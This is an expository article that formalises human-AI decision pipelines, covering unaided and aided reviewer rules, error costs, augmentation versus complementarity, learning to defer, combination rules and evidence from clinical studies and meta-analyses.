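# How to write a human-AI decision pipeline formally: the classifier, the unaided reviewer and the aided reviewer

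## The task, the model and the reviewer's two decision rules

In a human-AI decision pipeline, a machine-learning model labels a case yes or no and a person, the reviewer, makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside the model's label for it, or a loan officer sees a predicted default before deciding whether to approve a loan. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers on such pipelines, on tasks from predicting reoffending to classifying cancer images, and argues that the field lacked a common framework for comparing them.

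The usual question about a human-AI pipeline is whether the person and the model together decide better than either would alone. Answering it takes three rules: what the model outputs, what the reviewer would decide without it, and what the reviewer decides after seeing its output. The first is a program that anyone can rerun, while the other two describe a person. Researchers model the third in different ways, though all their approaches need the same basic components. Some hold the reviewer's unaided rule fixed and only choose who handles which case. Some treat the reviewer as weighing two sources of evidence. Others fit a model of the reviewer to people's past responses to advice, or compare the decisions a person would make on the same case with and without the model.

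### The case, the score and the verdict

A case is a triple (x, u, y), where x is the model's input, u is the evidence that only the reviewer sees, and y is the correct label, 0 or 1. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) uses the moderation of an online forum as its running example. In that example, x is the text of a message, and y is 1 if the message ought to be flagged. The moderator may know about an event outside the platform that the message alludes to, and that knowledge is u. The paper uses Z for the human's expertise, which can overlap with the model's input. Here u is only the part the model lacks, so it is empty for some cases.

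The model turns x into a score s = f(x) between 0 and 1. The model verdict m is 1 when s is at least a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Whoever runs the pipeline chooses t. When t is lowered, the model's sensitivity (the share of positive cases it labels 1) rises or stays the same, and its specificity (the share of negative cases it labels 0) falls or stays the same.

### Two rules for one reviewer

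The unaided rule h0(x, u) is the probability that the reviewer decides 1 on a case without any model output. The aided rule h1(x, u, a) is the probability that the reviewer decides 1 after seeing a, where a stands for everything the pipeline displays from the model. The display may be the bare verdict m or the score s, and it may also include an explanation or a statement of how accurate the model has been. Lai and colleagues list all of these among the things experimenters have shown people. Each display has its own h1, so an experiment with bare verdicts measures a different rule from one with scores and explanations, even with the same people and the same model.

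Each decision is a yes or a no, but the decision rules use probabilities because people do not always give the same answer to the same evidence. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 document examiners judged some of the same material twice and repeated 68% of their conclusions exactly. Both groups could also give answers between yes and no, so the changes were not all flips from one to the other. Most of the changed fingerprint decisions became "inconclusive", and only 1% of the pairs of handwriting conclusions were diametrically opposed. A pipeline that forces a yes or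 a no will presumably turn some of these smaller changes into flips.

The probability can also average over reviewers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) studied 401,682 women in English breast screening, where two readers independently interpreted each woman's mammograms. If any reader in the pool might get the next mammogram, h0 is the chance that a reader drawn from that pool recalls the woman. This is enough to compute average errors, but it doesn't show the gap between the best and worst readers.

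A decision probability is different from a degree of belief. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write the human's judgement first as a probability given the features of the case, and then as a probability given the features and the model output. These probabilities are degrees of belief, and their reviewer always picks the more likely label. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the answer is 1 therefore picks 1 every time and has a decision probability of h0 = 1.

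Papers in this area also use the same letters for different objects. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses X for the correct label, while Punzi and colleagues use it for the model's input. Campagner and colleagues use H for a decision the human has already reached, while *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the human's evidence.

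| Here | Campagner and colleagues | Amin and colleagues | Punzi and colleagues | Rastogi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct label y | X | Y | Y* | y* |
| reviewer's evidence (x, u) | left implicit in the situation S | H | X and Z | D |
| model output, m or a | A | A | Y_M | f(M) |
| unaided decision, from h0 | H | δ(H) | h(X, Z) | likelier label given D |
| aided decision, from h1 | F = c_S(H, A) | δ(H, A) | accept or reject, given X, Y_M and Z | likelier label given D and f(M) |

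The clash over H matters because a rule that combines two finished decisions cannot distinguish a reviewer who leaned slightly towards "no" from one who was certain of it, while a rule that combines evidence can. Campagner and colleagues recover this detail by letting their combination rule vary with the situation S, which they do not model further.

### What an error costs

A miss is a decision of 0 on a case whose label is 1, and a false alarm is a decision of 1 on a case whose label is 0. Let c1 be the cost of a miss and c0 the cost of a false alarm. The risk of a rule h is its average cost over the cases it will meet:

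R(h) = E[ c1 · y · (1 − h) + c0 · (1 − y) · h ]

E is the average over cases. On a positive case only the first term survives, and it charges c1 times the probability of deciding 0; on a negative case only the second does. The formula covers h0 and h1, and it covers m too, as a rule that only takes the values 0 and 1. If a share p of the cases is positive, it becomes

R = c1 · p · (1 − sensitivity) + c0 · (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

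The costs also determine the best threshold for the model if its score s is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of all cases with a score of 0.3 are positive. Labelling a case as 1 then has an expected cost of (1 − s) · c0, and labelling it as 0 has an expected cost of s · c1. Labelling it as 1 has the lower expected cost when s exceeds c0 / (c0 + c1). This threshold is one half when the two costs are equal, and one sixth when a miss is five times as costly as a false alarm.

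### Augmentation and complementarity

Augmentation means that the aided reviewer has lower risk than the unaided one (R(h1) < R(h0)). Complementarity also requires the aided reviewer to have lower risk than the model (R(h1) < R(m)). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call the first "human augmentation" and the second "human–AI synergy". Amin and colleagues add the term "impairment" for when the aided reviewer does worse than the unaided one.

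Augmentation is easy to achieve when the model is better than the person. As Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the person can achieve it by always following the model, but then it is unclear why the person is there, legal and ethical reasons aside. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that show the difference between augmentation and complementarity. Both used the same interface and participant pool, and the model was 73% accurate in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, which is augmentation without complementarity because 69% is still below the model's accuracy. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the model, which is both.

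Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation on average but no complementarity. That average partly reflects how the experiments were run. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported these experiments and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answers as they went. The estimated performance gap between the human-AI combination and the better of the human or the AI alone was slightly positive with such feedback and slightly negative without it. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and no experiment had deliberately varied the feedback, so the evidence that feedback helps is only suggestive.

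Clinical data show a similar split. Campagner and colleagues tabulate seven diagnostic studies, some with real models and some with simulated ones. By their counts, the aided clinicians were more accurate than the unaided ones in all seven studies and more accurate than the model in three. In a study of knee MRI scans, radiologists alone had an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the simulated model and 0.77 for radiologists with its advice.

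Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity on a finite labelled dataset, which is what an experiment produces. They note two consequences. Nobody can check complementarity when a decision is made, because the check needs the correct labels. Complementarity is also relative, so a poor reviewer and a poor model can achieve it by being slightly less poor together. Risk, as defined above, concerns future cases, so we can only estimate it from a dataset.

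### An invented example

The clinical figures above are accuracies, which weight a miss and a false alarm equally. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much that choice matters. It covers 1,000 cases, 200 of them positive, and the last column counts a miss as five false alarms.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Errors | Cost at 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
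| Unaided reviewer, h0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 280 |
| Model verdict, m | 0.90 | 0.85 | 20 | 120 | 140 | 220 |
| Aided reviewer, h1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 24 | 72 | 96 | 192 |

The reviewer makes 120 errors and the model makes 140, so the reviewer does better if all errors count equally. If a miss counts as much as five false alarms, the model does better, with a weighted total of 220 against the reviewer's 280. The reviewer makes 20 more misses and 40 fewer false alarms than the model, so they tie when a miss counts as much as two false alarms, and the model does better when a miss counts for more than that.

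The aided reviewer does best on both measures here, so the pairing shows complementarity by either one. Compared with the model, the aided reviewer makes 4 more misses and 48 fewer false alarms. If a miss counts as more than twelve false alarms, the model alone has the lowest weighted error and the pairing no longer shows complementarity. It still shows augmentation under any weighting, because the aided reviewer makes fewer errors of both kinds than the unaided reviewer.

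The mix of cases matters in the same way. If costs are equal again and every sensitivity and specificity stays the same, but 400 of the 1,000 cases are positive, the unaided reviewer makes 140 errors and the model makes 130. Whether the reviewer is more accurate than the model therefore depends on the population of cases as well as on the reviewer and the model.

The comparison also depends on the threshold t. The model's row is for one value of t. If that value suited equal costs, a lower one might bring the model's cost at a ratio of five to one below 220, perhaps below 192. A fair test of complementarity uses the model's best threshold for the stated costs. But if the reviewer sees the verdict m, changing t changes the verdicts shown, and h1 has to be measured again.

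### Accepting a verdict and choosing a label

Some papers describe the reviewer as accepting or rejecting the model's verdict, others as picking a label after seeing it. Punzi and colleagues take the first route: their oversight policy is a function of the case, the model's prediction and the human's expertise, and its output is "accept" or "reject". With two labels these are the same object. Let g(x, u, a) be the probability that the reviewer accepts. Rejecting a 1 leaves only 0, and rejecting a 0 leaves only 1, so

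h1 = g when m = 1, and h1 = 1 − g when m = 0.

We can also recover g from h1 by reading the same two lines in reverse, so every accept-or-reject policy corresponds to exactly one aided rule. Campagner and colleagues use the same fact when they switch between recording labels and recording who was right, because any one label, together with the pattern of who was right and wrong, determines the other labels.

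The aided reviewer removes an error by rejecting a wrong verdict and adds one by rejecting a right verdict, so the aided reviewer's errors equal the model's errors, minus the wrong verdicts rejected, plus the right verdicts rejected. In the invented example, the model makes 140 errors and the aided reviewer makes 96, so the reviewer rejected 44 more wrong verdicts than right ones. These totals are consistent with as few as 52 rejections (48 that removed errors on negative cases and 4 that added errors on positive cases), or with several times as many if the errors removed and added mostly offset each other.

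For the same reason, the share of verdicts that a reviewer accepts is a poor guide to accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the extreme case, in which a model is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only the model's incorrect verdicts, but 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

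One limit of the equivalence is that it requires exactly two labels. With three or more, "reject" does not determine which label the reviewer chose instead, and Ferrario and colleagues note that the final decision may then be a label that neither the person nor the model had proposed. Adding an "inconclusive" option to two labels, like the one fingerprint examiners have, is enough to break the equivalence.

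A reviewer can also accept a verdict without relying on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the recommendation, which for two labels is the average of g. But a reviewer who would have said 1 anyway accepts a verdict of 1 without needing it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise notes that in experiments that record a first decision, nobody can infer reliance when that decision agrees with the advice.

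The aided reviewer's final decision can differ from both their own first judgement and the classifier's verdict. A reviewer who first thought 1, and then sees a verdict of 1, can still end on 0. In the spinal X-ray study that Campagner and colleagues tabulate, this kind of reversal, where the first judgement and the verdict agreed but the final decision went against both, occurred in 26 of 288 recorded decisions. The aided rule h1 allows for it, unlike models in which the reviewer only selects between the two answers.

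The two forms are equivalent as functions, but people asked to approve a verdict may well behave differently from people asked to enter a label. If so, the approval screen and the label-entry screen produce different aided rules, each of which can be written in either form.

### Reviewers who must decide and overseers who may step in

So far the reviewer decides every case. Many systems instead act on the model's verdict by default and let a person intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these arrangements by the person's causal role. The person is a gate if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution, and a switch if the process runs by itself but they can prevent or change its output. On this account, a person whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, however routine signing off has become, and a person who has a limited time to veto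 is a switch.

The formula above also applies to an overseer who looks at each case in time to act. Let v be the probability that the overseer steps in and reverses the verdict. The final decision is then m with probability 1 − v and the opposite label with probability v, so g = 1 − v. Decisions stop if a required reviewer is absent, but if an overseer is absent, every verdict takes effect and the log looks the same as if the overseer had checked each one and agreed.

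The rules h0 and h1 describe a reviewer who must decide a case, so some kinds of oversight do not fit the notation. Someone who audits last week's decisions and then adjusts the system changes f or t for later cases but does not decide the earlier ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes stopping an AI process among the interventions an overseer needs to be able to make, and stopping a process does not assign a label to a case.

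### What the notation leaves open

Writing the parts down settles what the words mean. It does not settle any of the following.

- The form of h1. A reviewer could ignore the display, so that h1 equals h0, or copy the verdict, so that h1 equals m, or do something that resembles neither. Nothing so far says which.
- The source of y. The label may come from a biopsy, a panel of experts or a later event, and under selective labels researchers see it only for cases that received one of the two decisions.
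- The content of u. It may hold real evidence about the label or nothing of use, and many models add an assumption of conditional independence: among cases with the same correct label, the reviewer's unaided judgement and the model's output are unrelated.
- Whether h0 and h1 stay fixed. A human-first protocol, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the model output, yields two decisions on one case, but committing to the first may change the second, and months of working with a model may change what the reviewer would decide without it.

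## Models that keep the reviewer's unaided rule fixed

The simplest approach is to leave out the aided rule h1. A designer collects decisions that reviewers made on their own, treats the unaided rule h0 as fixed, and builds the pipeline around it. An organisation may already have years of such decisions from before it had a model. The designer doesn't have to guess how reviewers will react to advice, and can estimate a pipeline's risk before any reviewer uses it.

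Researchers have kept the reviewer's unaided rule fixed in two ways. Under deferral, each case goes either to the model or to the unaided reviewer. Under a combination rule, both judge every case, and h1 is a function of h0 and m.

### Deferral and the system loss

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a model that can either label a case or pass it to a human decision-maker. They treat that person as a "fixed, unknown black-box" who may have information that the model lacks. In the notation used here, let d(x) be 1 if the pipeline sends the case to the reviewer and 0 if the model decides it. Let L(y, h) be the cost of applying rule h to a case with label y, which is the expression inside the average in the earlier definition of risk. The risk of the whole pipeline is then

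R(d, m) = E[ (1 − d(x)) · L(y, m) + d(x) · L(y, h0) ]

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, call this the system loss. They write h for the classifier and m for the expert's decision, the reverse of the usage here. Each case adds exactly one of the two costs. The aided rule h1 does not appear because the reviewer sees only the cases routed to them, and sees those without the model's output. The routing rule d depends on x alone because the pipeline has to route each case before anyone has looked at u.

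An older method, called rejection learning, gives the model a constant penalty for every case it passes on. Madras and colleagues prove that this is a special case of deferral, in which the human has the same loss on every case. Real reviewers' losses vary from case to case, so rejection learning can pass on the wrong cases. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would have the model pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide them itself.

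To minimize the system loss when costs are equal, the pipeline should defer when the reviewer's chance of being right, given x, is at least as high as the model's. Suppose that 70% of the cases with a certain x are positive. The model does best by labeling them all 1, which makes it right 70% of the time. The pipeline should then defer if reviewers get 80% of these cases right, but let the model decide if they get only 60% right. When costs are unequal, the rule compares expected costs instead of chances of being right.

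The strongest argument for deferral is that the best routing rule can't have a higher risk than the reviewer alone or the model alone, because "always defer" and "never defer" are both possible routing rules. Its risk is lower than both if the reviewer's expected loss is lower on some inputs and the model's is lower on others. A routing rule estimated from limited data may not achieve this, but the designer can check it on held-out cases.

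### Why the model should be trained for the pipeline

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the most accurate model possible and adding the routing afterwards works if the model is flexible enough to represent any function of x. If it isn't, the most accurate model may be the wrong one for the pipeline. In their example, the model can only draw a straight boundary between positives and negatives. A straight boundary works well in the smaller of two groups of cases but not in the larger one, where the expert makes no errors.

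The table below illustrates such a situation with invented numbers. Group A has 600 cases and group B has 400. The last column shows the results if the reviewer handles group A and the model handles group B.

| | Right in A | Right in B | Right alone | Right in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewer | 600 | 240 | 840 | |
| Model trained for its own accuracy | 450 | 300 | 750 | 900 |
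| Model trained on the system loss | 330 | 380 | 710 | 980 |

The second model makes 40 more errors than the first when used alone, but the pipeline makes 80 fewer errors with it. The second model's errors in group A don't affect the pipeline's output, because the reviewer decides those cases.

The system loss is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother one. They add a third output, "defer", to the model's outputs for 0 and 1. For every past case, training pushes up the output for the correct label, and if the reviewer got the case right, it also pushes up "defer". They prove that minimising this loss over all possible functions gives both the best classifier and the best routing rule. In the example where 70% of cases are positive and reviewers get 80% right, the outputs for 1, 0 and "defer" settle in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. "Defer" is the largest,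 so the case goes to the reviewer.

Training needs only x, the correct label and the reviewer's decision for a set of past cases, not a record of u. If moderators tend to know something useful about a certain kind of message, their past decisions on such messages will be more accurate, and the routing rule learns this from those decisions and the correct labels. Madras and colleagues add that the decisions can come from many people, not just the one who will receive the cases.

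The original experiments tested the training method more than working pipelines. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in several tasks. Later theory has loosened some of the assumptions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for training with missing expert annotations and for deferring to experts who vary.

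### Combining two judgements

Deferral is no use where a person has to decide every case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model a person who does so with the algorithm's prediction to hand. They divide the cases into groups, which they call regimes, so that the unaided human has the same expected loss on every case in a group, and so does the model. Let R_i(h0), R_i(m) and R_i(h1) be the three risks within group i. The authors make two assumptions:

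- The aided risk in a group depends only on the other two risks in that group. Two groups with the same pair of risks have the same aided risk.
- The aided risk in a group lies between the other two, or equals one of them.

It follows that the aided risk in each group is a weighted average, where w_i is a weight between 0 and 1 on the human:

R_i(h1) = w_i · R_i(h0) + (1 − w_i) · R_i(m)

In their worked example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the loss is the average error in grades. There are two equally common groups. The unaided doctor's loss is 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, and the model's is 0.35 and 0.65. Averaged over both groups, the doctor's loss is 0.75 and the model's is 0.5. The first two rows below use Donahue and colleagues' weights. The third row swaps the weights of the first, and the last uses the doctor or the model in each group, whichever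 has the lower loss.

| Weight on the doctor (group 1, group 2) | Aided loss, group 1 | Aided loss, group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.635 | 0.785 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.538 | 0.525 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.415 | 0.515 | 0.465 |
| 0, 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.425 |

In the first row, the aided doctor has an average loss of about 0.79, worse than either the doctor or the model alone. The aided loss lies between the other two in each group, but the average is worse because the doctor relies on their own judgement where it is poor and on the model where the model is poor. The second row shows augmentation without complementarity, and the last two show complementarity.

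The average weight on the doctor is one half in every row, so the rows differ only in where that weight falls. Averaging the formula over the groups makes this exact:

R(h1) − R(m) = E[w] · (R(h0) − R(m)) − Cov(w, R_i(m) − R_i(h0))

When the model is better on average, the first term is the loss from giving the doctor any weight. The covariance is the pairing's gain from giving the doctor more weight in the groups where the model does relatively badly. In the example, the loss is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The covariance is 0.16 with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which exceeds the loss, but only 0.10 with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, which doesn't.

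If the doctor gives the model the same weight in every group, the covariance is zero and complementarity is impossible. In this example, a doctor who always weights the two sources equally would have an average loss of 0.625. Complementarity is also impossible if one source is at least as good as the other in every group, because the aided risk can then never fall below that of the better source. A pairing can improve on the unaided doctor in every group only if the model is better in every group, so a pairing that shows complementarity must leave at least one group no better off or worse off.

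A doctor can't learn from any of this which group the next patient belongs to. Donahue and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows the groups, and they doubt that real people pick the better source each time. Their framework describes what a given pattern of weights achieves, but not how a reviewer could find a good one.

### Why confidence alone gives no guarantee

Confidence is the obvious clue. Reviewers usually have some sense of how sure they are, and the model supplies a score, so one could follow whichever source is more confident or average the two. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such rule is safe for every population of cases. Their theorem has four conditions:

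- Each source gives a probability that the label is 1, and each is calibrated. For the reviewer this is a degree of belief, not the decision probability h0.
- A fixed rule turns the probabilities into a yes or a no. It uses no other information and no randomness.
- Only the number of errors counts, so a miss costs the same as a false alarm.
- The sources' probabilities may be related to each other in any way at all.

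Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate source, whatever the population. This is a much lower bar than complementarity. Even so, they prove that every reliable rule must follow the same source on every case, except possibly where another source is completely certain and gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (When the chosen source is at exactly one half, the rule must always give the same answer.)

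The proof's method also produces small examples. The one below has 34 cases and tests the rule of averaging the two probabilities and answering 1 if the average is above one half.

| Number of cases | Reviewer's belief | Model's score | Correct label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
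| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

The reviewer and the model are both calibrated. For example, the reviewer has a belief of 0.8 on 15 cases, 12 of which are positive. Each alone gets 29 cases right. Averaging the two gets 28 right, because it answers 1 on all six negative cases.

Averaging fails because calibration describes each source separately. The reviewer's 0.8 is accurate over all 15 cases where it occurs, but the label is always 0 in the three where the model's score is 0.4. Peng and colleagues point out that even a belief of 0.95 may be badly off once the other source's probability is known. Certainty is the exception because no further information can change it, so they suggest a design in which one source normally decides and the other overrides it only when completely certain.

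The theorem is compatible with people and models helping each other. A sample of cases like these, with both probabilities and the correct labels recorded, would show that 0.8 paired with 0.4 always goes with a label of 0. A rule that answers 0 on those pairs gets all 34 cases right. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require either this kind of joint data or some independence between the sources, and they doubt that anyone can ensure independence between a person and an algorithm. Deferral avoids the problem because its training data record how the reviewer did on each kind of input. The theorem also depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. If the goal is a probability with a low squared error, averaging the two probabilities is never worse than using the worse of the two sources.

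The theorem covers rules that use one probability from the person and another from the model on every case. It is therefore stronger than Campagner and colleagues' description of it, which is that it covers rules that use only the overall accuracy of each.

### Eight patterns of right and wrong

If reviewers record a decision before and after seeing the model's verdict, we can measure the effect of the pairing by counting the patterns of right and wrong answers. Campagner and colleagues write each pattern as three digits for the reviewer's first decision, the model's verdict and the final decision, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table lists the eight patterns with the counts from their knee MRI study.

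| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI count |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 |
| 010 | The reviewer kept a wrong answer against a right verdict | 238 |
| 011 | The reviewer switched to a right verdict | 46 |
| 100 | The reviewer gave up a right answer for a wrong verdict | 21 |
| 101 | The reviewer kept a right answer against a wrong verdict | 202 |
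| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 |

The aided accuracy is the share of patterns that end in 1, and the unaided accuracy is the share that begin with 1. Patterns that do both cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Writing P for the share of decisions with a given pattern,

aided − unaided accuracy = P(001) + P(011) − P(100) − P(110)

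The model's accuracy is the share of patterns with 1 in the middle, so in the same way

aided − model accuracy = P(001) + P(101) − P(010) − P(110)

There is complementarity when both differences are positive. Campagner and colleagues state this condition as two inequalities:

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

The left sides measure how well the reviewer settles disagreements with the model. The right side is the net harm from decisions that go against an answer the reviewer and the model shared. If reviewers never make such decisions, the right side is zero. Complementarity then requires only that, in disagreements with the model, reviewers are right more often than wrong both when they keep their answer and when they switch. For single yes-or-no decisions with both kinds of error weighted equally, Donahue and colleagues' second assumption also amounts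 to never going against a shared answer, because it requires the final decision to be right when both sources are right and wrong when both are wrong.

In the MRI study, the radiologists' final decisions corrected 47 errors in their unaided first decisions and introduced 32 new ones, a net gain of 15 correct decisions. Compared with the model, the final decisions were right in 203 cases that the model got wrong and wrong in 249 that it got right, a net loss of 46. The gain over the unaided radiologists is only weak evidence of augmentation. If the 79 changes were independent coin flips, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 32 would occur about one time in nine.

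### Seven clinical studies

The published counts do not match the stated numbers of readers and cases. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans would make 1,440 decisions, but the MRI counts add up to 1,548. In the ECG study, 21 readers and 20 recordings would give 420 decisions, but the counts add up to 840. In the spinal X-ray study, the expected total is 84, but the counts add up to 288. The accuracies that Campagner and colleagues report do agree with their counts, so the table below uses shares instead of counts. The first two columns of figures are in percentage points, and the last shows how often reviewers kept their first answer when the verdict contradicted it.

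| Study | Aided minus unaided | Aided minus model | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | +1.0 | −3.0 | 87% |
| ECG | +7.1 | −3.6 | 68% |
| Spinal X-ray | +9.4 | +10.4 | 56% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | +4.9 | −5.6 | 70% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | +2.6 | −0.5 | 74% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | +1.6 | +4.3 | 73% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | +3.4 | +7.3 | 47% |

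The unaided clinicians were more accurate than the model in the three studies that showed complementarity (spinal X-ray, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions) and in no others. Their lead in the X-ray study was only 3 decisions out of 288.

The counts from the four failures suggest that reviewers deferred to the model too little. Campagner and colleagues instead explain the failures by a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it, but reviewers in all four studies kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements. Wrong answers kept against a right verdict outnumbered right answers given up for a wrong one by more than five to one. In the MRI study, the radiologists had 284 chances to switch from a wrong answer to a right verdict and took 46 of them. When they disagreed with the model and kept their own answer, they were wrong more often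 than right.

The radiologist's first answer and the model's verdict were both wrong in only 83 of the 1,548 decisions, or 5.4%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when at least one of the two was correct would have been 94.6% accurate, while the aided radiologists were 77.3% accurate. No real reviewer could pick perfectly, so 94.6% is a generous ceiling. It depends only on how often the radiologist and the model are both wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) expresses this overlap as a correlation between the person's errors and the model's, and defines a complementarity threshold in terms of that correlation.

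### What the meta-analyses found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues measures the gap between augmentation and complementarity using Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.23. On tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as in the pipelines described here, that shortfall was 0.27.

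When the human was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues note that averaging the two performances can't explain this, since an average could never beat both. They suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

That may be so, but Donahue and colleagues' formula offers a simpler explanation. If reviewers mostly keep their own answers, as they did in most of the clinical studies, the average weight on the human is high. When the model is better, that weight adds a lot of error, and the reviewer has to be very good at choosing when to keep their own answer. When the human is better, the error added by the weight on the model is (1 − E[w]) · (R(m) − R(h0)). This is small because the model gets little weight, so a few well-chosen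 switches to the model's answer are enough. Reviewers who are equally good at settling disagreements could therefore achieve complementarity in one setting and miss it in the other.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later found the same pattern with newer systems. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combinations fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. These studies include writing and other open-ended work, and the inclusion criteria exclude simple classifiers, so the results don't apply directly to a yes-or-no pipeline. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

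Both analyses contain a little evidence on dividing up the work, which is the idea behind deferral. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was 0.22 above the better of the two, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true difference could easily be zero. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results against both baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Splitting a task into parts also differs somewhat from deferral, which sends each whole case to either the person or the AI.

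### If seeing the output changes the reviewer

The main objection to treating h0 as fixed is that seeing the model's output may change how a reviewer examines the case. A radiologist who knows the model has flagged a scan may search it for longer, or may stop at the first abnormality that would explain the flag. In either case, the radiologist no longer applies h0, and h1 cannot be written as a function of h0 and m.

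The clinical counts are weak evidence of this. In the ulcerative colitis study, the first answer and the verdict were both wrong but the final answer was right in 52 decisions, while both were right but the final answer was wrong in 15. The difference of 37 accounts for just over half of the aided clinicians' net gain of 70 decisions. A reviewer who only chose between the two answers could not have produced this difference, but the verdict may not have caused it. These clinicians looked at each case twice, and people sometimes change their answers on a second look without any advice, as the fingerprint examiners did. Separating the two effects would take a group that looked again without seeing a verdict.

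The objection matters when the reviewer combines their own judgment with the model's output, because the form of h1 is then an assumption about a person. It matters less under deferral, where the reviewer never sees the output. The reviewer also doesn't see it if they record an answer and software combines that answer with the model's score. The final decision is then a function of the answer and the score by construction.

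Even then, the approach has the practical advantage of needing only existing data. Before anyone changes how reviewers work, a designer can run the model on past cases that have correct labels and recorded unaided decisions. The designer can then count how often the model and the reviewer are both wrong, see which kinds of case each handles better, and calculate the loss any proposed routing rule would have incurred. If the two fail on the same cases, there is little to gain from testing a display that shows only the model's verdict. If they fail on different cases, the designer has a benchmark for judging the aided reviewers later.

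It is less clear how often such data exist. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real settings people make no independent decision before the AI becomes involved. If they are asked to make one, they may anchor on their first answer. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* that it is unrealistic to expect records for a new decision-maker under every form of support.

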